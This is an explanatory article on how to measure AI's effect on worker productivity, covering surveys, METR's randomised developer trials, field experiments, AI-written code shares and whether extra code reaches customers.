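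Linking a survey to usage records removes the error that comes from relying on people's memory of how they used AI. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of a random sample of Claude users and linked the answers to up to 20 of each person's sessions. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions, leaving a final sample of about 9,700. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, choosing from five answers that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all". Nearly six in ten chose a higher answer for the next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

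This question asks what AI could do, so the answers are closer to a measure of exposure than of time saved. The respondents also differ from other workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and the survey excluded infrequent users. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most hopeful about their pay and job security. If enthusiasm also affects estimates of time saved, a survey of regular users will overstate the saving even when every answer is sincere.

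### What AI researchers report about themselves

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of people who build AI, the median estimate was about 4 times the output. The poll covered only projects that staff would have worked on regardless, which usefully excludes an app that somebody built only because it was easy. But this restriction doesn't exclude Cadillac tasks inside a project. A researcher who would have studied the same model anyway might still count the elaborate dashboard she built to display her results.

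Anthropic gave two reasons for discounting the figure but did not say by how much. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the definition, and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still found the overall claim plausible. "Output" is also open to interpretation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests defining a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff magically did four hours of work in every hour instead. By that definition, a researcher who writes four times as many scripts may have gained less than that.

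METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings in a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers, between February and April 2026. Respondents answered one question about speed and three different questions about value to themselves, their teams or their leadership. The median speed-up was 3x, while the medians for value were between 1.4x and 2x.

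An example from METR shows how a large speed-up can add little value. An academic spends 36 hours of her week on her usual work and 4 hours building a small website with AI. By hand, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. Her week's work would then have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up is 3.9, even if the website adds very little to her research. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's polls think about their work this way. Some of the gap between the polls' figure of 4 and METR's value figures could still be real, since Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview and may have had more practice with AI agents.

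Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more, thought that one had probably reported speed or quantity instead of value, and lacked the information to judge the other two.

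METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may be more accurate because they know that people tend to overestimate, or they may have corrected too far. AI may also help less with their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. They estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later. People who believe that AI has improved quickly could easily remember their earlier gain as smaller than it seemed at the time, which would make the rise look steeper. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare answers given at the time instead of relying on memory, and check how accurate the forecasts were.

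### Questions that reduce the errors

The simplest question, "How much faster does AI make you?", leaves people to decide which tasks to consider and what to compare them with. METR asked seven staff a more specific question each day, but it was about the tasks they had done with Claude Code that day, which encouraged them to count Cadillac tasks in full. Better wording can deal with several of the errors separately.

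| Source of error | A question that reduces it |
|---|---|
| Checking and failures left out | "How long did the task take in total, including checking, corrections and attempts you threw away?" |
| Cadillac tasks | "Without AI, how many months would you need to produce work as valuable as last month's?" |
| Work done only because of AI | "Which of these tasks would you have done by hand?" |
| Unclear baseline | "Compared with having no AI at all, including last year's models, how much more did you produce?" |

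The question about equally valuable work is close to one of METR's. METR also asked how many people with the same skills but no AI a team would have to hire to replace the respondent. It expected higher answers to this question, because people sharing a job lose time to coordination, but the answers weren't clearly higher. A third question asked what fraction of the value would remain without AI. Its answers should have matched those about months but didn't, which suggests that many people find it hard to put a number on value. Asking two questions whose answers should match at least helps researchers identify respondents who answer inconsistently.

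Enthusiastic respondents are a sampling problem, so rewording survey questions does little to fix it. A company can survey everyone on a team and report how many answered. METR also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they may judge a colleague's gain more soberly than the colleague does.

Researchers can also estimate the value of AI tools by asking people how much money they would give up to keep them. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. But the question was hypothetical, and employees' answers leave out any gain to their employers. METR would like to repeat the question with a real chance of losing access for a month, and to ask employers how much they would need to be paid to give up the tools.

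Careful wording does little to make survey answers more accurate if respondents can't tell how fast they are working. In an earlier METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

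## Measuring productivity with controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, researchers allow AI for some people or some tasks, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. Researchers who rely on transcripts or surveys have to guess how the work would have gone without AI. METR could tell that the developers it studied were wrong about their own speed only because it had made them do some of their work without AI.

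Researchers should choose at random who gets the AI. Suppose a company finds that staff who use AI finish 30% more reports than staff who don't. The difference may arise because the users are more motivated or have easier reports. In a large trial, random assignment makes the two groups about equal in motivation and in the difficulty of their reports, so any difference in results must come from the AI or from luck. Statisticians can calculate how much luck is likely to matter. They usually give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 such trials.

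Studies without random assignment can remove only some of these differences. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used activity records from Microsoft's office programs at several large companies. Among people who used the AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, adoption was associated with a 21.2% increase in actions in programs such as Word. Counts compared changes over time, so someone who always writes a lot doesn't distort the result. But someone who takes on a big report in March may use both Word and AI more that month, and the extra work would then be counted as an effect of the AI.

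A trial usually randomises access to AI rather than its use. If AI makes users 20% more productive but only half of the people with access use it, the group's average gain is 10%. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the 10% figure, while a worker deciding whether to use the tool is more interested in the 20% figure.

### Choices in designing a trial

The simplest method is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, but some programmers are several times as fast as others, so it takes a large trial to detect a modest effect. Randomising each task instead allows each programmer's work with AI to be compared with her own work without it, so a trial needs far fewer people. However, the two conditions can then affect each other. If an AI system explains part of the code to a programmer on Monday, she may use what she learned in a no-AI task on Tuesday, which would make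 the AI look less useful than it is.

The researcher must also decide who picks the tasks. Giving everyone the same assignment makes the results easy to compare, but the assignment may not resemble real work. In an early trial by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot needed 56% less time than those without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that most software work is very different from this task and that the models had probably learned from many similar programs.

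Letting people bring their own tasks makes an experiment more realistic, but the measured gain will tend to be larger for tasks they chose with AI in mind than for their old tasks, as in METR's example of the engineer.

Time is a good measure only if the work is the same in both groups. Counting output avoids the need for timing, but the count can rise without anyone getting more done, such as when a developer splits one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) into three. Other trials measure quality or how people work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a field experiment on how AI affects teams' performance, their social engagement and how they combine expertise.

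A trial that lasts a few hours mostly measures how people perform with a tool they are still learning. Extending it to a year captures more of the learning, but the comparison group may gain access to AI before the trial ends.

### The early studies

In 2023 Noy and Zhang published *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a trial with 453 college-educated professionals. Each did writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a short report, and a random half got access to ChatGPT. The AI group took about 40% less time, and graders rated the quality of its work about 18% higher. The tasks were short and required little knowledge of a particular company or client.

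Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied real jobs in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). A software company gave about 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies, introducing it in stages. The economists compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. The gain was about a third for novices and close to zero for the most experienced agents. The staggered introduction wasn't a randomised trial, so the result depends on the assumption that the early and late groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

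Cui and colleagues randomised access to an AI coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the result as 26% more completed tasks among 4,867 developers, with larger gains for the less experienced. It also cites estimates that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. The experiments had practical problems. Few developers used the tool at first, and the comparison group at Microsoft got access soon after use picked up. Only a few hundred developers took part at Accenture, and the third company quickly gave everyone the tool.

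### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to combine real tasks with an outcome that developers could not inflate. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, sent the finished work through the project's normal review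 and reported the time they spent, including any corrections after review.

They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple average, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But by chance the coin had sent slightly harder tasks to that group, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to correct for difficulty:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The developers made the forecasts before the coin toss, so the result of the toss could not have influenced the forecasts. The formula compares AI-allowed tasks with no-AI tasks of similar expected length, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to allowing AI. Allowing AI increased the time by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

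Nobody had expected this. Becker and colleagues had also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
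| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers knew which of their tasks were long. Their time forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and their view of it barely changed after months of using it.

### Explanations for the slowdown

The slowdown is odd because developers didn't have to use AI, and any who noticed the effect could have stopped. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it didn't help.

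The other four concern the projects and the tools. The developers knew their code so well that AI added little to their knowledge, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who was new to a particular tool thought AI had saved him three hours on it. The projects were also big and complex, which made it easy for the AI to change the wrong part of the code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data.

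Screen recordings showed that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they were allowed to use AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing instructions and were idle slightly more often.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations, most of which would have made the slowdown an artefact of the experiment:

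- **Cheating.** Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden.
- **An unfamiliar editor.** Those who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.
- **Wrongly reported times.** The length of the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks.

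The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. Developers may have done more thorough work when they had AI, although those who said so were slowed down less than the others. They may also have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If so, the tool had a benefit that completion times don't measure. Nate Rush, who helped lead the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial measured only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity.

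These explanations are tentative because 246 tasks are too few to test 21 explanations separately. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 would pass by chance.

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen people is a very small sample, but the study randomly assigned 246 tasks, so the comparison between the two conditions is better than one would expect from so few people. The confidence interval starts only two points above zero, and one of Becker and colleagues' alternative methods gave a somewhat wider interval, so AI may have made little difference to these developers. It is much harder to believe that AI saved them 20% of their time, as they thought, because that figure is far outside the interval.

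A small sample is also weak evidence about other developers. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a talk to software engineers, Becker (2025) accepted that expert maintainers of mature projects are a narrow group. He argued that results from them are still informative about AI research, because the code that AI companies run their services on may be more like a mature project than a throwaway script. If AI can't speed up work on that kind of code, that work could hold back the rest of the research.

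Critics also said the developers had too little practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots or similar tools. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between developers who had used Cursor and those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks changed little. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI. But another developer later said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. When Becker and colleagues added him to that group, the group's speed-up fell to roughly zero. In his talk, Becker called the evidence weak and said a learning curve remained possible.

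Practice could also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Someone who relies on AI for a year may become slower without it. A trial would then show a large speed-up even if she were no faster with AI than she was before she had it. Such a trial measures what she would lose if she lost AI now, which may be more than she gained by adopting it.

The participants also knew when they were using AI, and Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that no one can make a placebo coding assistant. Some developers said they used AI too much because they were in a study, but their results did not clearly differ from those of developers who said they used it as normal.

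The most serious objection to applying the result today is the age of the tools. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before coding agents could reliably finish long pieces of work. Becker and colleagues wrote that better models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to late 2026, but the trial remains good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

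### METR's 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how much newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects contributed more than 800 tasks. The design was almost the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) published estimates in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
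|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some readers took this to mean that AI now made developers 18% more productive. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects that claim. The 18% is a reduction in time for ten people, and both new intervals include zero effect.

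METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

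An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. Ana and Ben each have ten tasks, and every task takes two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of Ana's tasks but cuts the other two to 30 minutes each. Ben uses AI heavily, and it cuts each of his tasks to one hour.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ana's and Ben's tasks | 40 | 27 | 32.5% |
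| Ben refuses to take part | 20 | 17 | 15% |
| Ana also holds back her two best tasks for AI | 16 | 16 | 0% |

The coin toss works perfectly in every row. A trial of the last eight tasks would correctly find that AI saves no time on them, but applying that result to all of Ana's and Ben's work would miss a saving of almost a third. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

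This argument assumes that people can tell where AI will help them. The developers in the 2025 trial were badly wrong about the average effect, but they may still have been able to pick out the tasks that suited AI best. If they couldn't, the tasks they held back would be no different from the rest, and losing them would make the estimate less precise without biasing it. METR reasonably considers its estimates a likely lower bound, but the trial can't show how far below the true effect they are.

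Some of the missing tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, which the developers would never have done by hand. A complete sample would therefore correct the estimate of time but not the estimate of value.

Participants can also bias a trial after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. Suppose a short task takes 1 hour without AI and a long one takes 5, and AI cuts each by 20%. The averages are 3 hours without AI and 2.4 with it. If developers abandon the long tasks when they can't use AI, the no-AI average falls to 1 hour, and AI appears to more than double the time.

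Agents also made it harder to record time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. If a developer works on two tasks at once for an hour and reports an hour for each, the records show two hours of work, and she appears half as fast as she was.

METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based on conversations with participants. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

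### Field experiments beyond expert programmers

The developers in METR's trial knew their work extremely well. In other recent trials, people worked on tasks they could barely do alone, and the gains were much larger. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomised access to AI among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some tasks were part of the apprentices' training, and others deliberately went beyond it. On the latter, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger where apprentices did worst without AI, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least on familiar work.

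The apprentices with AI understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards, but they may not have been able to repeat the work alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested for this in a trial with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who attempted data-science problems outside their skills. Consultants given ChatGPT and trained to use it scored higher than the others on three tasks, though lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. An employer who measured only their task scores could easily conclude that they had learned data science.

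These trials measure how well people do on tasks that researchers set. They show that AI lets people attempt more kinds of work, but they don't measure how much more an IT department or a consulting firm would produce in a year with it.

Becker has described a hackathon, a short programming contest, that METR held to test AI's effect on new projects rather than mature ones. A random half of the teams could use AI, and several judges scored each project. As he recalled, teams with AI scored about four percentile points higher. The result was very noisy and METR had not published it, so it only weakly suggests that starting from scratch doesn't guarantee a large gain.

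The largest recent study of coding agents at work is observational. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced agents, the amount of code rose by 30% on average, but their rate of completing tracked tasks and major features did not change significantly. Companies chose when to introduce agents, so other changes at the same time may have affected both results. Still, the study covers far more ordinary work than any of the trials, and it suggests that a trial measuring only lines of code could show a large gain even if companies completed no more features.

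### When people won't work without AI

If the best users refuse to work without AI, researchers need to make refusal less likely or stop asking them to. METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, since people may accept a week without AI more readily than several months. It could also go back to giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding tasks that suit AI. Randomising people instead of tasks would also reduce this withholding, but METR expects even more people would refuse, because some would have to do all their work without AI. This design would also need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

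Another option is to compare an older model with a newer one, so that all participants have some AI. For example, one trial might find that last year's model cut the time for a task from 80 minutes to 60, and a later trial that this year's model cuts it from 60 to 45. Together, the results imply that people work about 1.8 times as fast with this year's model as with no AI. This holds only if both trials used similar people and tasks, and the 80-minute baseline becomes less meaningful the more often the tasks change.

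Companies that test their own products can lose the baseline in the same way. The blog post *The Missing Arm* (2026) describes a typical case: a company tests an AI feature once against no AI, then tests only new versions against old ones. Eighteen months later, the product, the users and the model have all changed, and nobody knows whether the feature is still better than no AI. The company could find out by keeping a small random group of customers without the feature, if it is willing to make them wait.

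With staggered access, people wait for a tool instead of giving one up. A company with 40 teams could draw lots to decide which 20 get a new agent in January and which get it in April. Everyone gets it in the end, so fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part. The random draw also improves on the customer-support study, which did not randomize who got access first. But the comparison lasts only three months, which may be too short for people to learn to use the agent well. If the waiting teams already use other AI tools, the trial measures only what the new agent adds to those tools.

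Researchers could also pay developers per finished task instead of per hour. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand pays $1,000, while the same task pays $100 if it takes 2 hours with AI. Some developers still held back such tasks from the experiment, so the extra pay evidently didn't make up for the tedium. A single fixed price would make this problem worse, because developers would earn no more for doing the task by hand than for doing it with AI. Researchers would have to offer a higher price when random assignment forbids AI.

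To set the prices, the researcher could ask the developer before the coin toss how much she would want for doing the task with AI and how much without. If she would do it for $150 with AI but wants $900 without, AI is worth up to $750 to her on that task (less if she is bargaining). Paying those prices would keep the task in the trial. The researcher could then count finished tasks per week, and developers who run several agents at once would no longer have to divide up their hours. But a fixed price also rewards people for finishing quickly and badly, so someone who doesn't know whether AI was used would have to check each finished task before the researcher paid for it.

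## Checking finished output

Paying programmers for each finished task makes sense only if finished tasks are worth something. A reviewer may reject a finished feature, the company may never release it, or customers may ignore it, so anyone measuring output has to decide at which stage to count it. Software companies have the richest records for this because most stages leave a log.

| Measure | How it can rise without the next measure rising |
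|---|---|
| Lines of code written | AI writes longer code that does the same thing |
| Changes merged into the codebase | The changes are minor, or belong to features that aren't ready |
| Releases (new versions published for users) | Nobody installs them |
| Use by customers | The product is free, or customers have switched from the company's other products |
| Revenue or profit | This is the last measure, but it also depends on prices, competitors and the economy |

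Activity can rise faster than results when AI hasn't sped up a later stage of the work. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 25. If AI doubles the writing to 40, the team can merge only 25 changes a week, 25% more than before, and the other 15 join the queue.

### How a company decides that AI wrote the code

One method counts characters in the editor. The formula in Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divides the number of characters programmers accept from AI suggestions by the number they accept or type. It leaves out pasted text, so code copied from a chatbot doesn't count.

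Coding agents are easier to trace because they leave configuration files and co-author marks. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched for these in 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that between 22% and 29% used agents. Autocomplete leaves no such traces, and developers often save an agent's work under their own names. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found Claude Code's signature on more than 5% of public commits (saved batches of changes) by early 2026 and called this almost certainly an undercount of AI-assisted coding.

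A company can also label whole pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that does this. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests had the AI label.

These methods can give completely different results for the same work. If a developer types 40 lines of a pull request and pastes the other 60 from a chatbot, AI's share is 0% by Google Research's formula, 60% by lines and 100% by label.

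Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026. The company calls this figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from ordinary software rather than from people. Its leaders' public estimate of "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code.

Pichai (2026) announced in April, in *Cloud Next ‘26*, that AI writes 75% of Google's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives earlier figures of 25% for October 2024 and 50% for autumn 2025. According to Keegan's *75%*, Pichai said that engineers approve all the code.

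The companies' figures don't show that Anthropic has automated slightly more of its coding than Google, because "new code" could mean characters, lines or whole changes, and could include code that Google never merged. Google's older formula suits autocomplete much better than agents that write whole files. If the company has changed its method, its own figures of 25% and 75% may not be comparable either.

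These choices can greatly change AI's measured share. In one month, a hypothetical company merges 1,000 lines of code, of which AI wrote 700, people typed 100 and ordinary software generated 200. AI's share is 70%, or 87.5% without the generated lines. If staff also had AI write 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, counting them would raise the share to 85%, or 94% without the generated lines.

A share also doesn't show whether AI replaced human work or added to it. If AI writes 80 of the 100 lines that a developer used to write each day, its share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but the total is five times as high.

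In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate lots of code of very little value. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they commit, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. They could agree on the 90% and still disagree about productivity, because the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much code is written or how valuable it is.

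### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and most of the rise was recent. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad the code. The average also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could fall if salespeople begin to code and would rise if occasional contributors stop. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to matter much.

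A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. There is some evidence of this from METR's randomised 2025 trial, in which ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI allowed. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to between 3.1 and 6.6 times. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and gets about 4.4 times.

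The developers in that trial used models from early 2025, and some of their extra lines may have been useful, such as tests or error messages. Kwa also argues that longer code can't explain most of the later rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, and people tell him that the newest models are not much wordier than the ones before. But he concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it. (He goes on to infer researcher uplift from lines of code, which requires a model of how coding combines with other work.)

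### A company that set out to double its output

Merged changes are harder to inflate than lines of code, but staff may try if managers set targets for merged changes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

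That ratio includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then adjusted for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a factor of 1.5, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or a factor of 1.25.

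The main estimate from this method was 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The later gain is less certain because developers chose how much to use AI, and those with a lot to deliver may have used it more. He and colleagues also tried two methods that compared developers only with people who had not yet started. These put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

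Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though this evidence is weaker if AI writes longer code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also used mature projects.

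The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. Output per hour may therefore have risen much faster than output per dollar.

### Review as the limit

The company merged 91% of pull requests at the start of the study and 85% at the end, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Quality therefore doesn't seem to have collapsed, but these rates would miss faults nobody had found yet. Also, if the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts rises as the company makes more changes.

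The merge rate became a weaker test of quality because the company changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
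| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Some of these were probably routine changes that didn't need it. But if AI reviewers miss the same kinds of fault that AI authors make, the company may not find those faults until much later.

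Human review still slowed the work down, and writing code faster had moved some of the waiting to this stage. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the final decision, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Anthropic describes the same bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before staff merge them. When the company tested it on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude.ai, which makes it a useful but incomplete check.

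Open-source projects may have even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A merged change is therefore an even weaker sign of quality in open-source projects.

### From code to customers

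Demirer and colleagues studied later steps in the chain, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter of AI tools with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks. They used developers from the year before because some of the apparent non-adopters in the same period might have been using AI privately.

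The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The claim that AI raises coding activity by 180% comes from the 2.8 figure for commits. The 180% is the sum of separate estimates of 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents used alongside the developer and 34% for agents working alone. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022, while the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group had a measured gain of 180%.

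The 30% gain in releases excludes the effect of agents working alone, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate it. Without those agents, the gain in commits would be about 145%, still far above 30%. The release estimate also covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI. That is a much smaller group, so part of the gap could come from comparing different people.

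The figures average each developer's percentage gain, which gives a lot of weight to people who had been doing very little. Among users of agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers but by 62% for the most active quarter. Total output would therefore rise by less than the average gain suggests.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues studied two tools without AI. Commits spiked after people adopted either tool. The increase didn't last for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but commits stayed about 23% higher for Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109% rise for agents, though they could explain some of it.

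The next thing to measure is whether people use the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise. Ratings of new iPhone apps and downloads of new Android apps were roughly stable, while downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

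The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users and that consumers are not finding better matches for their tastes. The second conclusion is less secure, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have found at least a small audience.

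These marketplace figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI. Flat use could mean that the new apps are poor, or that people have no more time for apps than before. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own staff, which may be valuable.

### Pay, hours and profit

Few jobs outside software leave such a detailed trail, so researchers often compare AI use directly with the records of firms or workers. Even for software, company-level results can be weak. The Harvard study found more code but no clear rise in completed tasks.

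Researchers can ask firms about profit directly in a survey, but the answers are hard to interpret. If 30% of firms report that AI has affected their profit, the same share as a year earlier, the effect may still have grown, since firms already in the 30% could have gained more than before. The answers also rely on firms' own judgement, and firms don't know what their profits would have been without AI.

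Profit may not reflect real gains in output. If every translation agency uses AI to halve its costs, competition may force them to halve their prices. Customers then get cheaper translations, while the agencies' profits may barely change.

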